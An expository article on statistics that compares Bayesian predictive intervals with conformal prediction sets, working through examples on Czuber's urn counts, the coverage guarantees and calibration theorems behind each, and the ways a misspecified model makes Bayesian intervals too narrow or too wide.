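# Bayesian predictive intervals and conformal prediction sets when the model is wrong

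## How a Bayesian interval and a conformal set are made

A prediction interval is a range for a quantity that nobody has observed yet, with a percentage attached, such as a 90% interval of 14 to 19 degrees for tomorrow's high. When the outcome is a category, the range becomes a list of candidate labels, and "prediction set" is the general name for both. Bayesian inference, which goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century, derives prediction sets from a probability model of the data. Conformal prediction can use any prediction method, and derives the set from the errors that method makes on past cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces conformal prediction to papers by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues from 1998 and 1999.

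Both methods can produce the same result, such as "90% interval: 11 to 22", but the 90% is a different probability in each case. The difference is easiest to see by building both intervals from the same numbers.

Around 1900 the students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn that held six balls, numbered 1 to 6, and put each ball back after noting its number. For every hundred draws they counted how often ball 1 had come up. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, print the first nineteen counts:

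The first nine are 17, 20, 10, 17, 12, 15, 19, 22 and 17. The other ten are 19, 14, 22, 18, 17, 13, 12, 18, 15 and 17.

The task is to give a 90% interval for the twentieth.

### The Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis starts from a model, meaning a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each value of an unknown parameter $\theta$. With the data $y$ held fixed and $\theta$ allowed to vary, $p(y\mid\theta)$ is the likelihood, which measures how well each parameter value accounts for what the analyst observed. The analyst also supplies a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, which spreads probability over the parameter values before the data come in. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it totals one:

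$$p(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

This is the posterior distribution of $\theta$. For a forecast, though, the parameter is only a means to an end. Each value of $\theta$ gives its own distribution for the next outcome $y^*$, and the posterior predictive distribution averages all of them, weighting each by the posterior probability of its $\theta$:

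$$p(y^*\mid y)=\int p(y^*\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta.$$

If predictions depend on an input $x$, such as a patient's age, $x$ is added to the conditions on both sides of the formula. The formula makes the usual assumption that the next outcome is independent of the earlier ones given $\theta$. Plugging in the single best value of $\theta$ instead of averaging over $\theta$ would give too narrow a distribution, because it treats an estimate as the true value.

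Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, work through the simplest continuous case: independent normal data with unknown mean $\theta$ and known variance, and a normal prior for $\theta$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. They set the known variance to 1. With a general variance $\sigma^2$ the same algebra gives a normal posterior whose mean and variance are

$$\theta_n=\frac{\mu/\tau^2+n\bar y/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2},\qquad \tau_n^2=\frac{1}{1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2},$$

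where $\bar y$ is the average of the $n$ observations. The posterior predictive distribution is again normal, with mean $\theta_n$ and variance $\tau_n^2+\sigma^2$.

For Czuber's counts, we treat $\sigma^2=14$ as known and use a loose prior with mean 15 and standard deviation 5. The nineteen counts average 16.53, so the posterior for $\theta$ has mean 16.48 and variance 0.72. The predictive distribution for the twentieth count has the same mean and variance $14+0.72=14.72$. Nearly all of that variance is the scatter of individual counts. The 0.72 comes from not knowing $\theta$ exactly, and it shrinks towards zero as counts accumulate.

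A credible interval is any set that holds the stated share of the posterior predictive probability, here 90%. Many textbooks reserve the name for intervals on the parameter, but the construction is the same. The central interval cuts 5% off each tail. The highest-density interval adds outcomes in order of predictive density, highest first, until they hold 90% of the probability. This gives the smallest set with that probability, which is how *Building Conformal Prediction Intervals with Approximate Message Passing* (2024) defines it. The two intervals coincide when the distribution is symmetric with one peak. For the twentieth count, both run from 10.2 to 22.8, or 11 to 22 in whole numbers, and the actual count was 16.

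A central interval and a highest-density set differ when the distribution is lopsided. *Chapter 8 Posterior Inference & Prediction* of the open textbook Bayes Rules gives an example for a parameter, the proportion of artists in major modern art museums who were born in 1965 or later. The central 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.24 and leaves out values just below 0.10 that are more plausible than the values it includes near 0.24. The difference is larger when the distribution has two separated peaks. A highest-density set can then consist of disjoint pieces, a property that *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (2026) uses, while a central interval may include the improbable values between the peaks.

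This whole construction is conditional on the model. A model is misspecified when no parameter value in it reproduces the real source of the data, or when the prior gives almost no probability to the value that does. Strictly, the model above is already misspecified, because a normal distribution allows a count of 16.3 and the urn does not, but this does no harm. A more serious error would be to keep the variance of 1 from the textbook case. The same formulas would then give a 90% interval from 14.8 to 18.2, which contains only nine of the nineteen observed counts. More data would not help, because the analyst fixed $\sigma^2$ in advance and the formula for the predictive variance does not use the observed scatter of the counts.

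### The conformal set

Conformal prediction needs a prediction method and some labelled cases that the method has not trained on. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps. In these steps, $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage, so $\alpha=0.1$ for 90% coverage.

1. Train a model on part of the data, and use it to define a conformal score $s(x,y)$: a number that grows as the outcome $y$ fits the prediction at input $x$ less well. For a numerical outcome the usual choice is the absolute error $|y-\hat f(x)|$, where $\hat f(x)$ is the model's prediction.
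2. Compute the scores of the $n$ cases in the calibration set, the labelled cases kept out of training.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and let $\hat q$ be the one ranked $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ exceeds $n$, set $\hat q$ to infinity.
4. For a new input $x$, return every outcome $y$ with $s(x,y)\le\hat q$.

On Czuber's counts there is no input, so the "model" can be a plain average. Let the first nine counts be the training data. Their average is 16.56, and the ten remaining counts, which form the calibration set, get these scores:

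| Count | 19 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 17 | 13 | 12 | 18 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.44 | 2.56 | 5.44 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 3.56 | 4.56 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 0.44 |

With $n=10$ the required rank is $\lceil 11\times 0.9\rceil=\lceil 9.9\rceil=10$, so $\hat q$ is the largest score, 5.44. The set is 16.56 plus or minus 5.44, which is 11.1 to 22.0, or the whole numbers 12 to 22. It also contains the true value, 16.

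The procedure is the same when the outcome is a category. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses an image classifier that outputs an estimated probability for each label, and defines the score as one minus the estimated probability of the true label. With 500 calibration images and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 451st smallest score. The prediction set for a new image contains every label whose estimated probability is at least $1-\hat q$, which means one label for an easy image and perhaps several for a hard one.

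### Why the ranks give coverage

The guarantee's only assumption about the data is that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though these are not independent. If the students had switched to a different urn after the nineteenth count, the twentieth would not have been exchangeable with the others. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti connects exchangeability to Bayesian models.

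Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be the calibration scores, and let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the new case at its true outcome, which is still unknown. Training fixed the score function without using any of these $n+1$ cases, so the scores are exchangeable because the cases are. If no two scores tie, the rank of $S_{n+1}$, counting from the smallest, is uniform on $1,\dots,n+1$, and the probability that it is at most $k$ is $k/(n+1)$.

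It remains to connect the rank with the prediction set. The new score has rank $k$ or lower exactly when at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, in other words when it does not exceed the $k$-th smallest calibration score. That score is $\hat q$. And the true outcome is in the set exactly when $S_{n+1}\le\hat q$. So, for $k\le n$,

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)=\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac{\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

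If $k$ exceeds $n$, the set contains every outcome, so it always covers the true one. Without ties, rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to the target coverage. If scores tie, breaking the ties at random makes the rank uniform again. Ties can only raise the coverage, because the set includes every outcome whose score equals the threshold.

The $+1$ in the recipe matters a good deal when the calibration set is small. With ten scores and a 90% target, leaving it out would put the threshold at the ninth-smallest score, which by the rank argument guarantees only $9/11$, or 82%, coverage. Including it puts the threshold at the tenth, which guarantees $10/11$, or 91%. With eight calibration cases, the threshold would be the ninth-smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the only 90% set the recipe can return is the whole number line. When the score is an absolute error, a 95% set with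 finite ends needs at least nineteen calibration cases.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the data distribution or the quality of the model. A bad model produces larger sets, because its large errors on the calibration cases lead to a large $\hat q$ and wide intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case of a score that is pure random noise. The sets still reach their coverage, but they are useless, because each is a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the truth at the required rate. Choosing the score is therefore the main practical task, and a Bayesian model can supply one, for instance through its posterior predictive density.

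The probability in the proof is marginal coverage, which is how often the set contains the true outcome, averaged over calibration data, new inputs and outcomes together. Input-conditional coverage is the coverage at one given input, or within one group of inputs, and it can differ a lot from the average. For example, a method that covers 99% of the time in one half of the population and 81% in the other has 90% marginal coverage. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the strict version, which requires coverage at every value of the input. The absolute-error score gives every input an interval of the same width, so if outcomes are noisier for some inputs than for others, the interval is too narrow for those inputs and too wide for the rest.

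### Refitting for every candidate

Split conformal prediction is wasteful with data. In the example, the nine training counts contributed nothing to the threshold and the ten calibration counts contributed nothing to the average. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses every case for both purposes, at a cost in computation. It takes each possible outcome $y$ in turn and treats it provisionally as the true one:

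1. Add the new case, with $y$ as its outcome, to the $n$ observed cases.
2. Fit the model to all $n+1$ cases and compute all $n+1$ scores from that fit.
3. Keep $y$ if the new case's score is no larger than the score ranked $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ among the other $n$.

Equivalently, the conformal set includes $y$ if, among the $n+1$ cases (counting the new one), the share with scores at least as large as the new case's score exceeds $\alpha$. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this share the conformal p-value, since it is used to test whether the new case, given the value $y$, looks like part of the same sequence as the rest.

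The set can also be made from all nineteen counts, with the average as the model. Adding the candidate 10 makes the average of the twenty numbers 16.2, so the candidate's score is 6.2. Only one other count, the 10 already in the data, scores as high. Including the candidate, the share of scores at least that high is 2 in 20, which does not exceed 0.1, so 10 is left out. Adding 11 instead makes the average 16.25 and the candidate's score 5.25. The two 22s and the 10 in the data score higher, so the share is 4 in 20 and 11 stays in. Testing the whole numbers this way gives the set 11 to 22, which is one value wider than the split version and happens to contain the same whole numbers as the Bayesian interval.

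That calculation took twenty-odd averages. A neural network would have to be retrained for each candidate value, and a continuous outcome has infinitely many. Practitioners therefore test a grid of values, use algebraic shortcuts that exist for certain models, or, most often, use the split version.

The score in full conformal prediction must be symmetric, meaning that reordering the cases in the data leaves every case's score unchanged. The rank argument requires this. When the candidate equals the true outcome, the enlarged data set consists of $n+1$ exchangeable cases, and a fit that ignores their order gives them $n+1$ exchangeable scores. (The fits at wrong candidates affect the size of the set but not its coverage.) A fit that singles out the new case breaks this exchangeability. This happens if we train once on the $n$ observed cases, use their errors as calibration scores and compare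 the new case against them. Those errors are too small because the model was fitted to the same $n$ outcomes. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would give every one of them a score of zero, and the "90% set" would shrink to a single point. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem because its model is trained on neither the calibration cases nor the new one.

### What is random and what is fixed

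Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, point out that Bayesian prediction yields a full probability distribution, whereas conformal prediction yields a rule for producing sets. The predictive distribution for the twentieth count gives the probability of any event, such as about 15% for a count above 20. The conformal set of 12 to 22 does not give probabilities for the counts within it.

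The percentages differ too, and Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, put the two statements next to each other. In the notation used above, the Bayesian one is

$$P_{\text{model}}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C\ \big|\ \text{observed data},\ X_{n+1}=x\big)=0.9.$$

Here the observed data and the new input are fixed, and so are the two ends of the interval. The parameter and the next outcome are random, and their probabilities come from the model and the prior. The conformal statement is

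$$P_{\text{real}}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ge 0.9.$$

In the conformal guarantee, the calibration cases, the new input and the new outcome are all random, so the threshold and the set are too. Their probabilities come from the real data source, which is fixed but unknown, and the inequality holds for every exchangeable source. The split version treats the trained model as fixed. The full version has no separate training set, so the fit varies with the data. Shafer and Vovk explain the timing with bets. Before any data arrive, it is safe to offer 19 to 1 that a 95% conformal set will contain the new outcome. Once the data are in and the set has been computed, the person who made the offer may want to withdraw it.

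The counts from Czuber's urn follow a binomial distribution with 100 draws and a chance of one in six, so we can calculate the true chance that each interval contains a new count. For the split conformal set, 12 to 22, it is 86%. This is compatible with the guarantee of at least 91%, which is an average over all the sets of ten calibration counts that the students might have produced. These ten happened to give a slightly low threshold. For the Bayesian interval, 11 to 22, the chance is 89%, close to the stated 90% because a normal distribution with variance 14 approximates the distribution of counts well. For the interval from the model with variance 1, which contains the whole numbers 15 to 18, the chance is 41%, even though the stated 90% is correct under that model.

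## Credibility and coverage: two meanings of a 90% interval

Calling a 90% interval well calibrated can mean that 90% is the right degree of belief in it, given the data and the analyst's assumptions, or that intervals made this way contain the outcome nine times in ten, which is the frequentist standard. *Frequentism and Bayesianism* (2014) traces the split to the definition of probability, which Bayesians take as a degree of knowledge and frequentists as a limiting frequency. The variance-1 interval for Czuber's counts meets the first standard but badly fails the second.

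The two standards are closer than that example suggests, because credible intervals have exactly their stated coverage in one kind of long run.

### Coverage averaged over the prior

Imagine a long series of problems. In each one, nature draws a parameter $\theta$ from the analyst's prior, then draws data $Y$ and a next outcome $Y^*$ from the model with that parameter. Let $C(Y)$ be the 90% credible interval, and let $c(\theta)$ be its coverage when the parameter is held at $\theta$. Then, for a continuous outcome,

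$$P\big(Y^*\in C(Y)\big)=E\Big[P\big(Y^*\in C(Y)\mid Y\big)\Big]=E[0.9]=0.9,$$

$$P\big(Y^*\in C(Y)\big)=\int c(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The first line averages over data sets, and each data set contributes exactly 0.9 because the analyst built the interval that way. The second line computes the same probability by averaging over parameters. So $c(\theta)$ must average 90% over the prior, but it can differ from 90% at any particular $\theta$, and in most applications there is only one $\theta$.

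A small case shows how far it can stray. Take a normal prior for the mean with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single observation $y$ with noise of variance 1. The posterior for $\theta$ has mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$, so the posterior predictive distribution has mean $y/2$ and variance $3/2$, and the 90% interval is $y/2\pm 2.01$. Now hold $\theta$ fixed. The distance from the centre of the interval to the next outcome, $Y^*-Y/2$, is normal with mean $\theta/2$ and variance $1+1/4$. The coverage is the probability that this distance lies between $-2.01$ and $2.01$:

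| True mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 93% | 90% | 81% | 68% | 33% |

The prior pulls every forecast halfway to zero. That helps slightly when the true mean is near zero, and does a lot of damage when it is 3, because the intervals then centre on 1.5 on average. The prior puts only about three chances in a thousand on a mean of 3 or more in either direction, so the bad cases barely touch the 90% average. An analyst whose true mean is 3 is in one of those cases every time. (More data would help here. With ten observations instead of one, coverage at a true mean of 3 rises to 89%. A wrong likelihood is a harder problem, since more data need not correct it.)

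With a flat prior, the interval becomes $y\pm 2.33$, which has 90% coverage at every value of $\theta$ and is about 15% wider. In *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (2011), the statistician Roderick Little notes that credibility and coverage also agree for normal regression with a suitable flat prior, but that for many problems no procedure, Bayesian or otherwise, has exact coverage at every parameter value. One such problem is comparing the means of two normal populations with different unknown variances.

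Metrologists have run into the same discrepancy. *Interval estimations in metrology* (2014) discusses "Willink's paradox", the finding that credible intervals for a measured quantity can contain it at a rate other than the stated one. The rates differ because Willink fixed the quantity and repeated the measurement, whereas the stated probability of a credible interval applies to a fixed reading and a varying quantity.

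The average over parameters is useful if the parameters vary from problem to problem and the prior matches the way they vary. Liu (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, recommends judging Bayesian methods by repeated sampling of both data and parameters, but warns that analysts rarely know the process that generates the parameters. In the example above, if the true means across many problems had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the average coverage would be 82%. In simulations, Liu also found credible regions that covered less often than they should under some parameter-generating processes, and proposes adjusting the regions until their coverage is valid in the frequentist sense.

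### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

The calculation above concerns one model applied over and over. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved something much more general about a forecaster who works through a single sequence of days, such as a meteorologist who announces each evening a probability of rain for the next day and then finds out whether it rained. The days need not be independent or alike. Dawid's only demand is that the forecaster be coherent, meaning that all the forecasts come from one probability distribution, $\Pi$, over everything that might happen. (The usual argument for coherence is that it protects the forecaster from combinations of bets that lose for certain.)

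Now let someone pick out a test set of days, using any rule that relies only on what the forecaster knows the evening before. Among the test days up to day $k$, let $p_k$ be the share on which the event happened and $\pi_k$ the average forecast probability. Dawid's theorem is that, with $\Pi$-probability one, if the test set keeps growing, then

$$p_k-\pi_k\to 0.$$

If the rule picks the days with a forecast near 30%, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run. The theorem also applies to intervals. If the event is "tomorrow's maximum temperature falls inside my 75% credible interval", the forecast probability is 75% every day, so the forecaster is certain that, in the long run, three quarters of the intervals will contain the maximum temperature.

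The proof uses the fact that, under $\Pi$, each day's forecast error (one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't, minus the forecast probability) has mean zero whatever has happened before. Dawid divides the error on each test day by the number of test days so far and adds up the results. This running total is a martingale, a process whose expected next step is always zero, and its variance stays bounded because $1+1/4+1/9+\dots$ is finite. The total therefore converges, and a standard lemma implies that the average error over the test days converges to zero.

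The theorem holds only "with $\Pi$-probability one", which means that the forecaster is certain of being calibrated, but the actual weather may not match the forecasts. Joseph Kadane pointed out, in a comment printed with the paper, that a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of no rain on every even-numbered day is perfectly coherent. By the theorem, that person is also sure of being perfectly calibrated, even though odd-numbered days may turn out to be dry.

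Dawid thought the result was a problem for coherence, and his argument deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose 80% of a long run of temperatures come out above the forecaster's medians. Most people would conclude that the medians were too low and raise the next one. But under $\Pi$ each temperature had an even chance of exceeding its median, independently of the others, and $\Pi$ already contains the forecaster's response to any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who corrects for the 80%, rather than treating it as bad luck, is therefore incoherent. Dawid advised treating one's own distribution like a computer program for medical diagnosis, and changing or discarding it when its predictions clearly conflict with reality.

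Kadane replied that nobody could write down $\Pi$ in full, since it would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology, and that no finite run of outcomes can contradict a statement about a limit. Both points are correct, though the second could be used to defend any forecaster against any evidence. Dawid had also left open whether some coherent distribution could correct itself well enough never to be miscalibrated, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Feedback also matters, since Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without knowledge of past outcomes a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under further conditions.

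Actual calibration, unlike expected calibration, requires an assumption about the world. Dawid assumes that the true distribution belongs to the model, that the prior does not exclude it, and that the data eventually identify the parameter. The forecasts then approach the true probabilities. The theorem can therefore be used to test the model, because a clear failure of calibration discredits it.

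Passing a calibration check is weaker evidence about a model than failing one. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of the days that follow a rainy one. A forecaster who treats the days as independent will forecast a 50% chance of rain every day and look calibrated over the whole record. The error shows up only when the test is restricted to days after rain, when the forecast is still 50% but the rate is 80%.

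### Calibrated Bayes

Calibrated Bayes centres on testing a Bayesian model against frequencies and replacing it when it fails. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, objected to the picture of a Bayesian who settles on one model in advance and then only applies Bayes' theorem, and wanted statisticians to use frequency calculations too. Rubin's ideal statistician, described in a passage that *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) quotes, reasons as a Bayesian but has probabilities that match the frequencies of real events. Little (2006), in *Calibrated Bayes*, developed this into separate roles for the two approaches, with Bayesian inference under a model and assessment of the model that can use frequentist methods.

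Little keeps the inference Bayesian because an interval with good coverage can still be a poor answer for the data at hand. In one of his examples, seven normal observations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the textbook 95% confidence interval for the population mean is $1\pm0.92$. The experimenter then mentions that the true standard deviation is at least 1.5, because of known imprecision in the instrument and other sources of variability. If it were exactly 1.5, the standard interval would be $1\pm1.11$. A Bayesian interval that builds the lower bound into the prior is wider still, $1\pm1.45$. The textbook interval still has exact 95% coverage over repeated samples, but the bound shows that this sample happened to have too little spread and that its interval is too narrow. Little knew of no interval that has exact 95% coverage and also properly accounts for the bound.

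Little also values the frequentist practice of studying repeated samples because it tends to keep inferences calibrated. Rubin's later paper *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* describes how a statistician can do this by creating a procedure with a Bayesian model, then evaluating it by frequentist methods in realistic situations more general than those the model assumed. For the one-observation interval above, the statistician would compute the whole table of coverages and ask whether true means of 3 are plausible in the application.

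Little, who defends this compromise, calls it sketchy about where inference ends and model selection begins. Dawid, who arrived at a similar view, saw no clear logical principles for deciding when a model has failed. He also saw no guarantee that a forecaster who keeps replacing models will end up better calibrated than one who stays coherent.

### This vehicle, or vehicles in general

The physicist E. T. Jaynes was more critical of the frequentist meaning. He gave the example of an astronaut who is about to board a space vehicle and wants to know the probability that it will work. The engineers' method has a 95% success rate over many vehicles, which is some comfort but does not give the probability for this vehicle, especially if its test data look worrying.

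An example that Jaynes used against confidence intervals gives some support to this complaint. A component cannot fail before an unknown time $\theta$, and then fails at a constant rate of one per unit of time. Three such components fail at times 10, 12 and 15. The average failure time exceeds $\theta$ by an amount with a known distribution, and the shortest 95% confidence interval based on that average runs from 10.2 to 12.2. But $\theta$ cannot be later than the first failure, at 10, so this valid 95% interval cannot contain it. A Bayesian with a flat prior gets 9.0 to 10 from the same data. *Optimal error intervals for properties of the quantum state* (2016) adds the opposite case. If the failures come at 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3, the same confidence procedure gives an interval that contains every possible value of $\theta$, but its stated confidence is still 95%.

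A frequentist can answer that the problem comes from basing the interval on the average. An interval based on the earliest failure time alone also runs from 9.0 to 10, and it has exactly 95% coverage at every $\theta$. So the example shows only that coverage alone does not pick out a sensible procedure. Conformal prediction is open to the same complaint. For yes-or-no outcomes, a conformal set can be empty, and therefore certain to be wrong. Almost 19% of the sets were empty in one experiment in *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021).

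Concern for the single case has also been used as an argument against Bayes. *Not only defended but also applied* (2010) discusses a remark the probabilist William Feller made in objecting to priors, that a quality control engineer cares about one particular machine and not about an imaginary population of machines. Feller's engineer and Jaynes's astronaut are both asking about one machine, but the engineer holds the machine's own $\theta$ fixed and wants its column in the table above, while the astronaut holds the vehicle's readings fixed and wants a probability given them.

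The best frequentist argument is that data can show a coverage claim to be false. *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability* (2013) observes that whether a single statement turns out true or false doesn't reveal its probability. If an astronaut is told that a vehicle has a 95% chance of working and it fails, the 95% may still have been right. But a claim about a procedure can be checked against repeated results. If only 70 of 100 independent 90% intervals contain the outcome, the claim is very doubtful, because if it were true, the chance of so few successes would be less than one in a million. Fong and Holmes call subjective Bayesian predictions non-refutable and "in this sense unscientific". Neyman (1977), who had invented confidence intervals forty years earlier, recalled with amusement a practising statistician who defended them because they "correspond exactly to certain needs of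 applied work".

The argument is weaker against a calibrated Bayesian, who also counts successes and failures and gives up the model if the success rate is wrong. It works best against a strict subjectivist, but a strict subjectivist may decline the test, as *The calibration question* (1984) does when it rejects limiting frequency as irrelevant to the probability of any single event. The argument also needs care when applied to conformal prediction, because the coverage of a conformal set is a theorem. Seventy successes in 100, each with its own fresh calibration set, would refute the assumption that the cases were exchangeable.

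Fong and Holmes recommend reporting both intervals because the two mean different things. They find the Bayesian argument more persuasive when there is an expert analyst and a carefully chosen prior, since decisions concern the data set in hand. They prefer the conformal interval when the aim is coverage on average under weaker assumptions. The choice can also depend on who the interval is for. A regulator approves a procedure that many people will use, and Deliu and Liseo point out that clinical trials under the US Food and Drug Administration must show explicit control of error rates even when their design is Bayesian.

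Fong and Holmes also suggest comparing the two intervals, since a large difference may mean that the Bayesian model is misspecified. For Czuber's counts, the variance-1 interval holds only a third as many whole numbers as the full conformal set, which would have given the analyst good reason to check the variance.

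## How a wrong model distorts the posterior predictive

The interval from the variance-1 model had a 41% chance of containing a new count from Czuber's urn, and a longer record of draws would not have fixed this. Bayes' theorem only compares the model's parameter values with one another. If all of them are wrong, the posterior usually still concentrates on the least wrong value, and the predictive distribution has that value's errors.

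### Convergence on the closest wrong model

The usual measure of how wrong a parameter value is comes from information theory. If $g$ is the density of the real data source, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $g$ to the model's density $p_\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_\theta)=E_g\!\left[\log\frac{g(Y)}{p_\theta(Y)}\right].$$

The average is over outcomes drawn from the true distribution. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is large when $p_\theta$ gives a low density to common outcomes.

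To see why the posterior seeks out the smallest divergence, take two parameter values with equal prior probability. After $n$ independent observations, the logarithm of their posterior odds is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{p_{\theta_1}(y_i)}{p_{\theta_2}(y_i)}\;\approx\;n\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta_2})-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta_1})\big].$$

The unknown $g$ cancels in the difference. If $\theta_1$ is even slightly closer to the truth, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with $n$. Unequal prior probabilities would only add a constant to the log odds.

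Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use a deliberately crude model of a coin, in which the chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the true chance is 0.6 and 100 tosses give 60 heads, the odds for 0.8 are about a trillion to one. The predictive probability of heads is then 80%, and more tosses will not bring it down to 60%.

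Suppose the model allows a coin's chance of heads to be only 0.2 or 0.8, and the true chance is 0.5. Both values are equally wrong, but the posterior usually comes to favor one of them strongly. An excess of ten heads or ten tails is enough to give one value odds of a million to one over the other, and 100 tosses of a fair coin have a 37% chance of producing an excess at least that large. This problem goes away if the model allows every chance between 0.2 and 0.8.

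Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, study smooth models with finitely many parameters. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the posterior shrinks around the parameter value $\theta^*$ with the smallest divergence. As $n$ grows, the posterior comes to resemble a normal distribution with variance $1/(nV)$, where $V$ measures how sharply the divergence rises as $\theta$ moves away from $\theta^*$. The uncertainty about the parameter therefore goes to zero, as it would in a correct model, and the posterior predictive distribution approaches $p_{\theta^*}$, but the distance between $p_{\theta^*}$ and $g$ does not shrink.

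Averaging over the posterior might seem to offer some protection, since a mixture of wrong distributions can be closer to the truth than any one of them. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain why this protection fades. The posterior is the distribution $Q$ over parameter values that minimises

$$-\int \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})}{n}.$$

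The first term scores each parameter value separately and then averages the scores. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and it vanishes as $n$ grows. Without the penalty, the best $Q$ puts all its weight on the single best-fitting value, even if a mixture would predict better. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, but half the outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean $-3$ and half from one with mean 3, both with variance 1. An equal mixture of $\theta=-3$ and $\theta=3$ would match the distribution of outcomes exactly. The posterior instead concentrates at $\theta=0$, and its 90% predictive interval, from $-1.6$ to 1.6, contains about 9% of outcomes.

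McLatchie and colleagues object that scientists do not treat a model with known faults this way. The standard model of cosmology predicts an expansion rate for the universe that conflicts with direct measurements, and collecting more of the same unexplained data does not make cosmologists more confident in the model.

### A noise level fixed at half its true value

In the simplest case, the analyst gets everything right except the amount of noise. The outcomes are normal with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 2, but the analyst fixes the standard deviation at 1. The closest parameter value is then the true mean, so the posterior finds the right centre. With a flat prior, the 90% interval for the next outcome is

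$$\bar y\pm1.645\sqrt{1+1/n}.$$

The distance from $\bar y$ to the next outcome really has standard deviation $2\sqrt{1+1/n}$. The coverage is therefore

$$P\left(|Z|\le\frac{1.645\sqrt{1+1/n}}{2\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)=P(|Z|\le0.82)=0.59,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The sample size cancels, so the coverage is 59% with ten observations and with ten million. The extra data only make the interval slightly narrower, from a width of 3.45 at $n=10$ to 3.29 in the limit.

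Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same model to study an interval for the mean itself. The posterior gives a half-width of $1.645/\sqrt n$, but the correct half-width is $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation. The interval's coverage is also 59% when $\sigma=2$, and it approaches zero as $\sigma$ grows and 100% as $\sigma$ approaches zero. In general, the posterior variance depends only on the curvature $V$, while the real sampling variance of the estimate also depends on how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from case to case. (Statisticians call the correct formula the sandwich covariance, because the variance of the slope sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$.) The two variances agree when the model is correct. For prediction, this mismatch matters less as data accumulate, because both variances shrink towards zero, but the error in the spread of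 individual outcomes remains.

The obvious remedy is to let the data determine the variance. The closest normal distribution to any source with finite variance has the same mean and variance as the source. Grünwald and van Ommen show that in a linear regression, the closest noise variance equals the actual mean squared error of the best regression. A free variance parameter therefore acts much like the conformal threshold, widening the intervals until they match the typical size of the errors. This is why many wrong models have respectable average coverage but fail in particular places.

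### Which errors make intervals too narrow or too wide

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, observes that the prior's influence declines as the sample grows, but that more data generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood. The table shows what remains of several errors with unlimited data. The noise is normal unless stated otherwise, and the model estimates everything the analyst has not fixed.

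| Error | Example | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Noise fixed too low | Standard deviation fixed at 1, really 2 | 59% |
| Noise fixed too high | Standard deviation fixed at 2, really 1 | 99.9% |
| Equal noise assumed | Standard deviation 1 in half of cases, 3 in the rest | 89% on average; nearly 100% and 78% in the two halves |
| Wrong curve | Straight line fitted to a parabola | 90% on average; 54% at the edges |
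| Tails too light | Normal model, Student's t outcomes with 3 degrees of freedom | 93% |
| Dependence ignored | All data from one instrument, next reading from another | 66% |
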